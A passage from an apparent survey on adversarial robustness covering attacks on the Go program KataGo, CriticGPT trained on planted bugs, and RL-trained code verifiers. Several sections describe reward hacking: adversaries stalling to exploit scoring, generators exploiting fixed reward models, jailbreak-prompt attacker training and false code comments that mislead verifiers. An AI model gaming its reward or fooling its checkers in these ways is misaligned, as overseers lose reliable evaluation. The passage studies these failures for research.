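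Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence after more training and tried two others. They used three standards for a robust program:

- *Human robustness.* The program makes no game-losing mistake that a person of ordinary skill, taking over at that moment, would consistently avoid.
- *Training-compute robustness.* Training an adversary that wins a given share of games takes a large amount of compute. The adversary may use no more compute per move than the program does.
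- *Inference-compute robustness.* The program's results against an adversary improve quickly as it searches more.

Experiments can only put an upper limit on the compute needed to train a successful attack, because a better attack might need less. For a win rate of 50%, that limit is at most the compute used to train the program itself, since an identical program would win half the games.

The table gives the main results. The last column includes the training of any earlier adversary from which the new one started.

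| Program attacked | Adversary | Visits by the program | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
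| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

By late 2023, KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for a year, and players had contributed further examples. The original adversary no longer won. But Tseng and colleagues report that fine-tuning the adversary against the defended KataGo raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence. The win rate was lower when KataGo searched more, as the table shows.

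Tseng and colleagues looked for a different kind of failure by starting another adversary from an early stage of the original training run, before the cyclic strategy had appeared. This adversary learned the gift attack, which relies on the superko rule forbidding moves that recreate an earlier position. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to take one back. The rule forbids that recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which they consider it superhuman.

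A program trained to find failures can exploit its reward, just as a generator can. At one stage in the search for this attack, 59% of the adversary's training games ran to the move limit, where the training program scored the board as it stood. Tseng and colleagues worried that the adversary would learn to stall in positions that counted as wins only because play had stopped. They first scored games that reached the limit as losses, which reduced their share to 22%, and then as worse than losses, which eliminated them.

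In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the new cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, which by the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of about 1.5% on KataGo's loss rate against it. But after another 293 GPU-days of training, an older cyclic adversary won 75% of games against the May version at 4,096 visits.

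### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had devoted less than 1% of self-play games to these positions. Tseng and colleagues wanted to know whether more training, on more varied positions, would work. They used iterated adversarial training, in which the victim trains until its results against the latest adversary level off, and the adversary then trains against the improved victim. They repeated this nine times. In each defence round, 18% of the victim's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play, meant to preserve its general skill.

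With 256 visits, the victim soon won more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained on, and it could still beat those from earlier rounds. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries otherwise played badly. The defence also seems to have weakened the victim's ordinary play, because the original KataGo network beat the final victim in 66% of games when both had 4,096 visits.

The last adversary, trained against this final victim, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It again used a cyclic attack, with a very small group inside the ring. A person would see only a slight difference from earlier versions and would find the attack no harder to defend against.

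In three of the nine rounds, the victim seemed more robust because the adversary trained against it won relatively few games. The last adversary also beat those three victims, so Tseng and colleagues think that the earlier adversaries got stuck during training and that the three victims were no stronger than the final victim. A developer who stopped after one of those rounds could have concluded that the victim was robust when the adversary was just weak.

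The last adversary came from the same nine rounds, so Tseng and colleagues also trained a new one that had never played the intermediate victims. It started from an early, non-cyclic stage of the original adversary and still learned a cyclic attack. With less than 5% of the final victim's compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help. A second new adversary also did well at low search and failed at high search.

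The defence helped mostly in games where the program did a lot of search. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo had still been easy to beat, but neither of the two new adversaries could easily beat the final victim. At 256 visits, however, the fresh adversary learned to win faster than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended KataGo.

### Changing the network

Most of the vulnerable programs, including KataGo, use convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Because a ring can extend over much of the board, Wu had suggested that these networks learn a local rule for whether a group is safe and that this rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, from scratch by self-play. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768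 visits.

The transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, although that adversary had never trained against it. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games even at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained for 2,632 processor-days in all and the transformer for only 563, so this attack took far more compute relative to its target than the others did. Still, it shows that convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

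*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The researchers played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary from positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against a purely convolutional network and in 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network evidently handles rings better, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and the vision transformer had also looked fairly safe against the old one.

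The KataGo project released its first transformer networks in July 2026 and began moving its self-play to them in August. Its announcements describe the networks as stronger and more efficient but give no results against cyclic attacks. The networks may benefit from years of added training positions, but how well they would resist a newly trained adversary is still unknown.

### Why the repairs did not generalise

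In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer says the cyclic attack persists because it covers so many different situations. The ring can be large or small and tightly or loosely connected, the group inside it may be safe, doomed or undecided, and the ring may have to race against another group outside. These features combine into a huge number of cases. Self-play covers ordinary fights well enough but rarely produces rings, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over sufficiently to rings. An adversary can keep winning with one weak case without finding the others, so training on its games fixes only a small part of the problem.

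He explains the gift attack differently. The shape is fairly common in ordinary games, where it is harmless, and the superko rule almost never affects which move is best. When he changed the superko setting in the attack positions, the network's evaluations did not change. His best guess is that the network had learned a generalisation that is nearly always right and had missed the exception. The mistake plays out within two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring.

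Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the weakness. A program that plays only against an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way may rarely explore unusual positions. But Ju and colleagues trained their networks on a million human games rather than self-play, and the convolutional one still misjudged rings, which complicates this explanation. A shortage of rings in the training data would explain both cases, but neither study tested this directly.

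More varied attacks are the obvious remedy, but they take a lot of compute. In the nine rounds, the attacks used 18 times as much compute as the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest training adversaries with less compute, self-play among a population of different strategies, and defences that keep updating while an attacker is learning. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on robust RL agents, describes MADRID, a search that does not train an adversary. It uses quality-diversity methods, which collect many different strong examples instead of a single best one. This addresses adversaries' tendency to settle on one trick, but a more varied set of failures is useful only if the network can generalise from it.

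### How far the lesson carries to language models

Go should be a good setting for building a robust program. An opponent can only place a stone or pass, the rules determine the winner, and the programs play far better than people. Language models, by contrast, accept almost any text, and people often disagree about whether an answer is good. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in such open-ended settings.

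However, Go also favours the attacker, because an adversary can play an enormous number of games against a frozen victim and learn from a reliable result after each. Errors in a language-model critic are harder to confirm. Code that can be run comes closest to Go in this respect, and researchers have used it to train code-writing and test-writing models against each other. Language models also learn from far more varied data than KataGo does, so a failure caused by narrow self-play may not have an exact counterpart in language models.

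Defences outside Go also have difficulty generalising from one attack to another. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes a history of defences that countered particular attacks but usually offered little resistance to other kinds. For instance, adversarial training stopped an early one-step method of altering inputs, and researchers then developed attacks that took several steps.

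Results with language models are more encouraging than those in Go, though the test was easier. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), an attacker model and a defender model trained against each other, with the attacker writing prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. Three established attack methods, which adapt their prompts to the model under attack, succeeded in 45%, 49% and 62% of cases against the original model, and in 7%, 10% and 25% against the trained defender. The smallest relative improvement was against the third method, whose prompts are the least like readable text and were not the main target of the training. None of these methods trains a new attacker from scratch against the finished defender, which is the test that the Go programs failed.

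Victim-play also resembles a common way of training language models, in which a developer freezes a reward model and trains a generator on its scores. Like the Go adversary, the generator learns only from its own outputs while its opponent stays fixed. The pressure to find exploits is usually weaker, because the generator starts from a useful model and training often penalises drift from it. But the generator has no equivalent of the rules of Go to determine whether a high-scoring output is actually good. Retraining the reward model on known exploits is like adding positions to KataGo's training data, and alternating between training the generator and the reward model, as in prover–verifier games, is like the nine rounds of KataGo training. In either case, a retrained reward model's success against old exploits is weak evidence that it will withstand a generator that has since trained against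 it.

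## CriticGPT: a code critic trained on planted bugs and tried on other tasks

No fixed rule can settle whether most chatbot answers are good, so people have to judge them. ChatGPT is trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from contractors' comparisons of answers. As the chatbot improves, its mistakes become harder for the contractors to spot. OpenAI built CriticGPT, the critic that caught the /safedir fault, to help them. It was the first RL-trained critic to be tested on a large scale with data from a working assistant.

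CriticGPT's closest predecessor relied on supervised training. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate human critiques of summaries. Contractors who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws. In summaries that people had written to mislead, contractors found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them.

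### Planting bugs and ranking critiques

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, as follows:

1. A contractor edits a subtle bug into Python code that ChatGPT wrote, describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review, and checks that a current critic misses it in at least one of three tries.
2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug. The ratings cover whether a critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed anything severe, whether it contains nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it is overall.
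3. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
4. The critic trains on the reward model's scores with PPO, an RL algorithm that limits how much each update changes the model.

In one example, the original code built a list of n separate empty lists. The contractor changed it to hold n references to a single empty list, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them. The code still runs, and the bug doesn't show until someone edits one of the lists.

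Humans therefore searched for the failures, and RL trained only the critic. OpenAI twice updated the critic that contractors had to beat, so much of the data targeted ChatGPT's weaknesses and much of it targeted the weaknesses of an early CriticGPT. OpenAI did not strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably subtler.

The planted bugs also made the ratings more consistent. Contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned a known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics using only rankings of critiques of code without planted bugs, the critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that disagreement among the contractors had produced a poor reward model. GPT-4 did the rating in this comparison because the results seemed too weak to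 justify a human evaluation.

RL had a side effect, which was to make the critiques shorter and more cautious. To offset it, the researchers added a search at the time of use. The search forces the critic to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, over four rounds. The first round produces four critiques, the reward model picks the best two, and each later round extends both of those in four ways, which makes 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques in all. The search returns the one with the highest value of

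reward + λ × (number of highlighted passages).

The constant λ sets how much each highlighted passage adds to a critique's score. Suppose one critique has a reward of 2.0 and two highlighted passages, and another has a reward of 1.7 and five. With λ = 0.05, the totals are 2.10 and 1.95, so the shorter critique scores higher. Raising λ to 0.2 changes the totals to 2.4 and 2.7, which puts the longer critique ahead. In its standard setting, CriticGPT highlighted four passages on average.

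### From planted bugs to natural ones

McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on planted bugs held out of training and on natural errors, meaning faults in ChatGPT's code that an earlier contractor had noticed and described. The natural errors were less severe on average and easier for people to find. They also leave out every error the contractor overlooked, and a critic would be most useful for catching those.

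On natural errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to other contractors' critiques in 63% of comparisons, without knowing who or what had written them. They also preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons with ChatGPT, which was prompted for the task but not trained for it. OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives only this second figure. On planted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in more than 80% of comparisons, and both models caught many more of the bugs than people did. The contractors who wrote critiques reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each critique. But they wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the libraries involved, so a specialist might well have done better.

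McAleese and colleagues compared RL-trained critics, without the search, with prompted ChatGPT models at several sizes and extended the trend. By this estimate, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much compute in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT did. They call this extrapolation naive, and it applies only to planted bugs, the kind the critic had trained on.

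The evidence on natural errors is mixed. The production version of ChatGPT had received more data and compute than CriticGPT, so the researchers also trained a ChatGPT model on a comparable budget. The RL-trained critic without search had higher precision and recall on natural errors than this model, so some of what it learned from planted bugs did carry over. But it could be less comprehensive than the production model, partly because it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

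This result is awkward for anyone hoping that RL will teach a critic to catch unseen types of failure. Complaints about rare types of error seldom earned reward in training, and RL made them less common than before. The search reversed much of this decline by making the critic write more comments. But it could choose only from complaints the critic was still able to produce, and it ranked them with a reward model trained mostly on planted bugs.

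Earlier work had shown that a detector trained on planted bugs can do much worse on real ones. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) used supervised learning to train a detector on Python functions in which a program had randomly swapped one variable for another. The detector was almost perfect on new bugs made the same way. On real bugs from public code repositories, its precision dropped by 7% and its recall by 56%. When the researchers added enough correct code to match the repositories, where correct functions can outnumber buggy ones by about 2,000 to one, precision fell to 3%. To address this, they trained the detector again on a few hundred real bugs mixed with about 100,000 correct functions.

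CriticGPT had two advantages over this detector. People carefully chose its bugs, in code that a chatbot had written, and its training started from a far larger and more capable model. But the difference between planted and real bugs persists with stronger models. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 language models review hardware designs. Of these designs, 42 had two versions, one with a real bug made by a code-writing model and one with an automatically planted bug. The reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504.

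The planted bugs in the hardware study were easier to catch than real ones because an automatic edit changes one visible symbol. Those in CriticGPT's data were harder than real ones, since OpenAI's contractors had to get them past a critic. Planted bugs can therefore be as hard as one likes, but CriticGPT's record shows that they still differ from real bugs. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant the bugs, which might make the bugs more like the errors that models make unprompted.

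### Bugs found and bugs invented

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks or bugs that did not exist. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but many more than people did. In one published sample, CriticGPT's comments on a function that encrypts a message all sound like sensible security advice, but at least one is false.

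The parameter λ adjusts this trade-off without retraining the critic, but nobody knows which value is best. A missed bug lets a faulty answer earn a high rating, while an invented one wastes a contractor's time and may lower the rating of a good answer. To find the best value, OpenAI would have had to collect separate ratings for each one and train a chatbot on them, which was too expensive.

Having a person edit CriticGPT's critique gave a better trade-off between comprehensiveness and invented problems than any setting of the search. The contractor could delete, change or add comments. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems, though more than those of people working alone. On natural errors, contractors preferred the edited critiques to unaided human ones in 60% of comparisons. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), mostly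 at Google DeepMind, write in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT could not help the human-AI team exceed the AI's own performance. That is fair for comprehensiveness but ignores the drop in invented problems.

General-purpose models also invent faults, not only critics trained by RL. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five general-purpose models on correct and faulty solutions to more than 700 programming tasks. The models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version. In Mahmud's study, the 12 models together rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times, although each model saw as many correct designs as faulty ones.

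Mahmud found that reasoning helped, which seems to conflict with Jin and Chen's findings on explanations. Three of the weaker models gained 11 to 16 percentage points in accuracy when they had to reason through the design before giving a verdict. But telling models to trace the logic step by step didn't help when the verdict still came first. Jin and Chen's prompts also asked for the verdict before the explanation, which may account for much of the difference between the studies. Repeated sampling didn't reliably correct errors in the hardware study, because a model usually gave the same wrong answer all five times.

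The best reviewer in the hardware study caught about 97% of the faulty designs and wrongly rejected about 2% of the correct ones. But if only one design in a hundred were faulty, about two-thirds of the designs it flagged would be correct. CriticGPT got limited practice at leaving correct code alone, because most of its training examples contained a planted bug. Its reward model learned from contractors' ratings, which were lower for critiques that invented problems, but most of those critiques were of code that had a real bug.

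### Answers that a contractor had rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT outside code. They took a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to programming, and had CriticGPT write one critique of each, without the search. If the critique claimed a problem, a person used it to review the answer. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique and gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

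The 6% and 24% figures measure different things, so they don't show that CriticGPT made reviewers four times as good at finding errors. The 6% is a share of "flawless" answers in general, whereas the 24% is a share of only those in which CriticGPT claimed a problem. If CriticGPT flagged 250 out of 1,000 "flawless" answers, reviewers would confirm problems in 60, the same number that a second contractor working alone would be expected to find in the full 1,000. If it flagged fewer than 250, the unaided contractor would find more in total. McAleese and colleagues do not report how many it flagged.

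Even in that case the critic would be useful, because reviewers would read only 250 answers instead of 1,000. The 24% measures precision, and it suggests that CriticGPT is a reasonable guide to which answers deserve a second look. The researchers could improve on it by starting with the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest, which raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of invented problems. Neither percentage measures how many faulty answers CriticGPT missed.

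The other difference is that the reviewers behind the 24% had read the critique. A critique can point out a real error that the reader would have missed, but it can also convince the reader of an error that isn't there. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems. In a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw an AI system's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much, while those who saw only the search results and quotations it had gathered trusted it more appropriately. CriticGPT's critiques are closer to the verdicts and explanations than to the search results and quotations.

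The 2022 work on summaries provides some evidence on the other side. The people who had written the misleading summaries also judged the flaws that contractors reported. They accepted 71% of the reports that contractors made with a model's help and 73% of those made without it, so help did not noticeably increase the share of false reports. But those contractors were looking for flaws in a short text, and a false claim about a programming library or a historical event may be harder to detect.

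A fairer test would give the same flagged answers to two groups of reviewers, one with the critiques and one without, and have specialists settle the disagreements. It would also include a sample of answers that the critic had not flagged, and critiques by prompted ChatGPT for comparison. Without the ChatGPT critiques, we can't tell how much of the result is due to training on bugs. GPT-4 had learned a good deal about subjects other than code before it was trained as a critic, and the reward model had also trained on general ChatGPT data. The 24% figure combines code with everything else. The result is encouraging evidence that a critic trained on code can be useful elsewhere, but it doesn't show that RL on planted bugs taught the model to recognise errors in other fields.

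### Harder problems and the missing training run

In one experiment on code, critiques did not significantly help contractors identify the correct solution. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of solutions to difficult competition problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between them and could not run the code. The critic was an early version that wrote one critique per solution, whereas the researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get any correct solutions. They suspect this imbalance in compute explains the result. The type of fault may also matter, since a planted bug usually sits in one place in otherwise sound code, while a failed solution to a hard problem may rest on the wrong idea throughout.

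The researchers also note that the code was short, with no multi-file projects, and that they did not examine faults spread over many lines. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer OpenAI has since built that works across whole repositories. Where tests exist, a program can also confirm a critic's verdicts, so contractors don't need to rank critiques.

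McAleese and colleagues never trained a chatbot on ratings made with CriticGPT's help, which is the largest gap in their work. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better ratings and that better ratings lead to a better model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested the first assumption with a weaker model in place of the human judge. A stronger model solved a programming task or a logic puzzle and defended its answer, and in some runs a critic of the same strength argued for or against it. The critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, mainly by stopping the judge from endorsing wrong answers. A single critique helped about as much as a longer exchange.

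In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and they did not train a model on the verdicts. Their condition fits the results for CriticGPT, which helped people with bugs that it could find more easily than they could, but was little use on competition problems that were also too hard for it.

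Ratings made with a critic's help could also pass the critic's blind spots on to the next model. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the ratings could make training worse. Their results suggest how this might happen. CriticGPT had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and contractors who started from its critiques deleted comments more often than they added them. Errors that the critic habitually omits would then tend to be missing from the team's critiques too, and training a chatbot on the team's ratings would do little to correct them.

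## Code verifiers rewarded by execution: which kinds of shift they survive

An execution reward comes from running code, usually against tests, whereas CriticGPT's reward came from contractors' rankings. As early as 2022, *CodeRL* used test results to train a critic that predicted whether a program would fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass, but the critic learned by supervised training rather than reinforcement learning.

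*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) uses RL with execution rewards to train verifiers, which are critics that return a verdict or a choice. Its verifiers choose the correct program from a short list. They read the programs without running them, so after training they can also judge code that has no tests. The experiment measures the effects of several kinds of distribution shift separately.

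### The task and the four test sets

The verifier sees a competitive programming problem and two to five attempted solutions, exactly one of which is correct. To build these sets, Venkatkrishna and colleagues selected 4,903 problems with reliable tests, usually about 25 per problem. They had language models write solutions in Python, C++ and Java, ran them all, and counted a solution as correct if it passed every test.

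The lists differ in which models wrote the programs and in how close the wrong programs are to correct. The weak generators were four open models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, and the strong ones were larger models from the same families, with 27 to 70 billion. The wrong programs pass at most half of the tests in an easy list and 70% to 90% of them in a hard list.

All 50,000 training lists contain easy contrasts between programs by weak generators. The four test sets use other problems:

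- *Same kind:* easy contrasts by weak generators, as in training.
- *Stronger generators:* easy contrasts by strong generators.
- *Harder contrasts:* hard lists by weak generators.
- *Misleading edits:* the same-kind lists with false comments added to the code. Some comments praise the wrong programs, for example by claiming that one is the official solution. Others disparage the correct program, for example by saying that a junior developer wrote it or that it contains an error.

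The researchers tried twelve kinds of edit on untrained models and kept the six that misled them most. They included equal numbers of lists with two, three, four and five items, so a verifier choosing at random would be right about 32% of the time.

### How GRPO learns from sixteen answers

Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained verifiers of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Hu and Chong also used for their critic of coding agents. For each list, the procedure is as follows:

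1. The verifier answers 16 times, each time writing out its reasoning before it makes a choice. The answers differ because the model samples its words at random.
2. An answer that names the correct program earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct, so the mean reward is 0.25.
3. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward. A correct answer is 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below.
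4. It divides these differences by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards, about 0.43, which gives +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. These values are the advantages.
5. An update makes the words of answers with positive advantages more likely and those of answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

As a formula, the advantage of answer i is

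Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

The rarer outcome in a group gets the advantage with the larger absolute value. If 15 of the 16 answers were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of 0.26 and the wrong one would have −3.87.

Older algorithms such as PPO train a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which is simpler but less precise. Shan, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) that GRPO gives every word of an answer the same credit. If the reasoning in an answer is sound for a page but the last line has an error, training makes the whole page less likely.

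### Stronger authors, nearer misses and false comments

The table shows how often each verifier chose the correct program. These verifiers had the longest reasoning budget in the study, 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer.

| Verifier | Same kind | Stronger generators | Harder contrasts | Misleading edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
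| 7 billion | 74.8% | 67.3% | 53.1% | 65.0% |
| 14 billion | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% | 83.7% |
| Random choice | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% |

The largest verifier lost 4.4 points when the programs came from stronger generators, about the same when they contained false comments, and 21.2 points on harder contrasts. Venkatkrishna and colleagues report average losses across their verifiers of 4.85 points for stronger generators and 14.2 for harder contrasts.

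Those averages make small verifiers look more robust than they are, because a verifier close to chance has few points to lose. The smallest lost only 8.8 points on harder contrasts, but that was half of its margin over random choice, compared with 38% for the largest.

The small effect of stronger generators seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that judges missed more of the errors that stronger generators made. Venkatkrishna and colleagues note the contrast with other domains, but their study design probably explains much of it. They kept the pass rates of the wrong programs in the same range for both groups of generators, so the stronger generators' errors were no closer to correct. In practice, a stronger generator is also likely to produce more near misses, and no test set in the study combines these two shifts.

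The drop on harder contrasts is more difficult to interpret, because these lists are both unlike the training data and harder in themselves. Training a verifier on hard lists would help separate the two effects by showing how much of the loss disappears. Venkatkrishna and colleagues did something close to this with the smallest model, training it on an equal mixture of all four kinds of list. Most training methods gained only a little from the mixture, so for a model of this size the drop seems to come mainly from the difficulty of the task rather than its unfamiliarity. They did not repeat the experiment with the 14-billion-parameter verifier, so we don't know how much of its 21-point loss such training would recover.

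The result on the hard test set is also the least certain of the four. Its 3,000 lists come from only 137 problems, compared with 1,051 for the stronger generators. Some of its labels may also be wrong. The researchers required the tests for each problem to accept more than 90% of known correct programs, so the tests can still reject some correct ones. A correct program that fails because of one faulty test will usually pass most of the others, so it is more likely to appear as a "wrong" program in a hard list than in an easy one.

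### What reasoning, fresh answers and mistakes contributed

GRPO takes a lot of compute. Venkatkrishna and colleagues removed one part of it at a time to find out which parts are needed to train a verifier. The table gives each verifier's average over the four test sets.

| Training method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRPO, long reasoning | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
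| GRPO with a short analysis instead of long reasoning | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| Fixed set of earlier answers, right and wrong (DPO) | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| The verifier's own fresh answers, right ones only (RAFT) | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |
| Supervised training on a fixed set of right answers | 18.0% | 41.1% | 58.6% |

Long reasoning helped the largest verifier most. Part of the difference in the table comes from the token budget, because the version with a short analysis could use only 4,096 tokens. When both versions had that limit, long reasoning added 2.4 points for the smallest verifier, 1.3 for the middle one and 8.4 for the largest. Raising the budget from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens added another 18 points for the largest verifier but only 7 for the smallest. At the researchers' assumed prices, the full run for the largest verifier cost about $29,000, more than four times as much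 as with the short budget.

Shan and colleagues found that reasoning also helped value models, which estimate the chance that a partly written answer will turn out right. On familiar mathematics problems, models that reasoned before giving an estimate had 20% less squared error than models that gave a number at once. The reduction was 39% to 53% on three less familiar sets of mathematics and science questions.

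On-policy training, in which the model learns from its own latest answers, mattered most for the smallest verifier. The alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses a fixed collection of answer pairs and makes the right answer in each pair more likely relative to the wrong one. Switching to DPO lowered the smallest verifier's score by 23 points, the middle one's by 9 and the largest one's by 7. Venkatkrishna and colleagues attribute this to the smallest model being right only about 1% of the time before training. That is far below chance, so it presumably often failed to give a valid choice. When a model succeeds so rarely, a fixed collection of right answers is very unlike anything it would write itself.

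Training on wrong answers helped about equally at every model size. RAFT samples fresh answers as GRPO does but trains only on the right ones, and it scored 12 to 13 points lower. It also became unstable in the largest model. Trained on all the right answers in each group, that model learned too much from easy lists and averaged 51%. Using at most five right answers per group raised the average to the 67% in the table. GRPO avoids part of this problem because a right answer on an easy list has a small advantage.

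Verifiers given plain supervised training on right answers scored 22 to 26 points below those trained with full GRPO, depending on verifier size. This supports the claim that RL makes better verifiers, but Venkatkrishna and colleagues report only an average over the four test sets for the supervised models, so we can't tell whether RL made scores drop less under shift or simply raised them everywhere.

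The other methods do have separate scores, and for the largest verifier the benefit of GRPO depended on the kind of shift:

| Largest verifier | Same kind | Stronger generators | Harder contrasts | Misleading edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRPO | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% | 83.7% |
| DPO | 82.6% | 74.4% | 67.6% | 71.1% |
| RAFT | 75.6% | 66.0% | 65.2% | 62.0% |

GRPO helped most against false comments, where it beat DPO by 13 points, and against stronger generators, where it beat DPO by 9. On harder contrasts, the three methods, all using long reasoning, scored within three points of each other, with DPO slightly ahead. GRPO with a short analysis scored only 44% on these contrasts, so long reasoning greatly improved easy-to-hard generalisation, while training on fresh answers and wrong answers made almost no difference. This fits the way GRPO works, because a verifier trained only on lists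 of easy contrasts can earn full reward without checking the unusual input on which a nearly correct program fails.

The middle verifier shows the same pattern. Doubling its budget from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens raised its score on familiar lists from 65% to 75% but left its score on harder contrasts at 53%. The largest verifier did improve on harder contrasts with the larger budget, from 62% to 67%.

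Sampling several answers from the verifier and taking a majority vote produced modest gains, but even with eight answers, none of the reduced training methods matched full GRPO.

### What the task makes easier

Every list in *Aletheia* contains one correct program, and the prompt includes this information. The verifier can therefore succeed by elimination, or by choosing the program that looks least suspicious, without confirming that any program works. If a generator produced five wrong programs, the verifier would still choose one. In ordinary use, a reviewer often has a single program to judge, or several that are all wrong, and must be able to reject every program. The scores in *Aletheia* do not measure how often the verifier would approve a faulty program shown on its own, so they cannot be converted into recall or precision.

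Venkatkrishna and colleagues also designed all the shifts in their main test, and none isolates a new type of fault. They report one result on outside data, from RunBugRun, which pairs correct programs with buggy versions from a large public collection of contest submissions. A 7-billion-parameter verifier chose the correct program in 73% of these pairs, where random choice would give 50%. It averaged 80% on pairs in the style of their own test sets. The verifier's skill evidently carries over to bugs from another source, although the problems still come from contests and each pair still includes a correct program.

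The false comments are a mild attack because the researchers chose them before training the verifiers and did not adapt them afterwards. In Go, KataGo's resistance to an old adversary poorly predicted its resistance to a newly trained one. The equivalent test here would be to train a generator on the verifier's choices and check the generator's programs with hidden tests. Venkatkrishna and colleagues call using a verifier directly in a generator's training the gold standard, but found that this took too many resources for a study with so many verifiers. They warn that their verifiers may be open to reward hacking, in which a generator earns high scores for wrong programs.

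### Rewarding a critique for the revision it produces

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic called CTRL to explain what a generator should fix, which a choice among programs does not do. The critic reads a programming problem and an attempted solution, then writes an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict. A fixed generator then revises the solution, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

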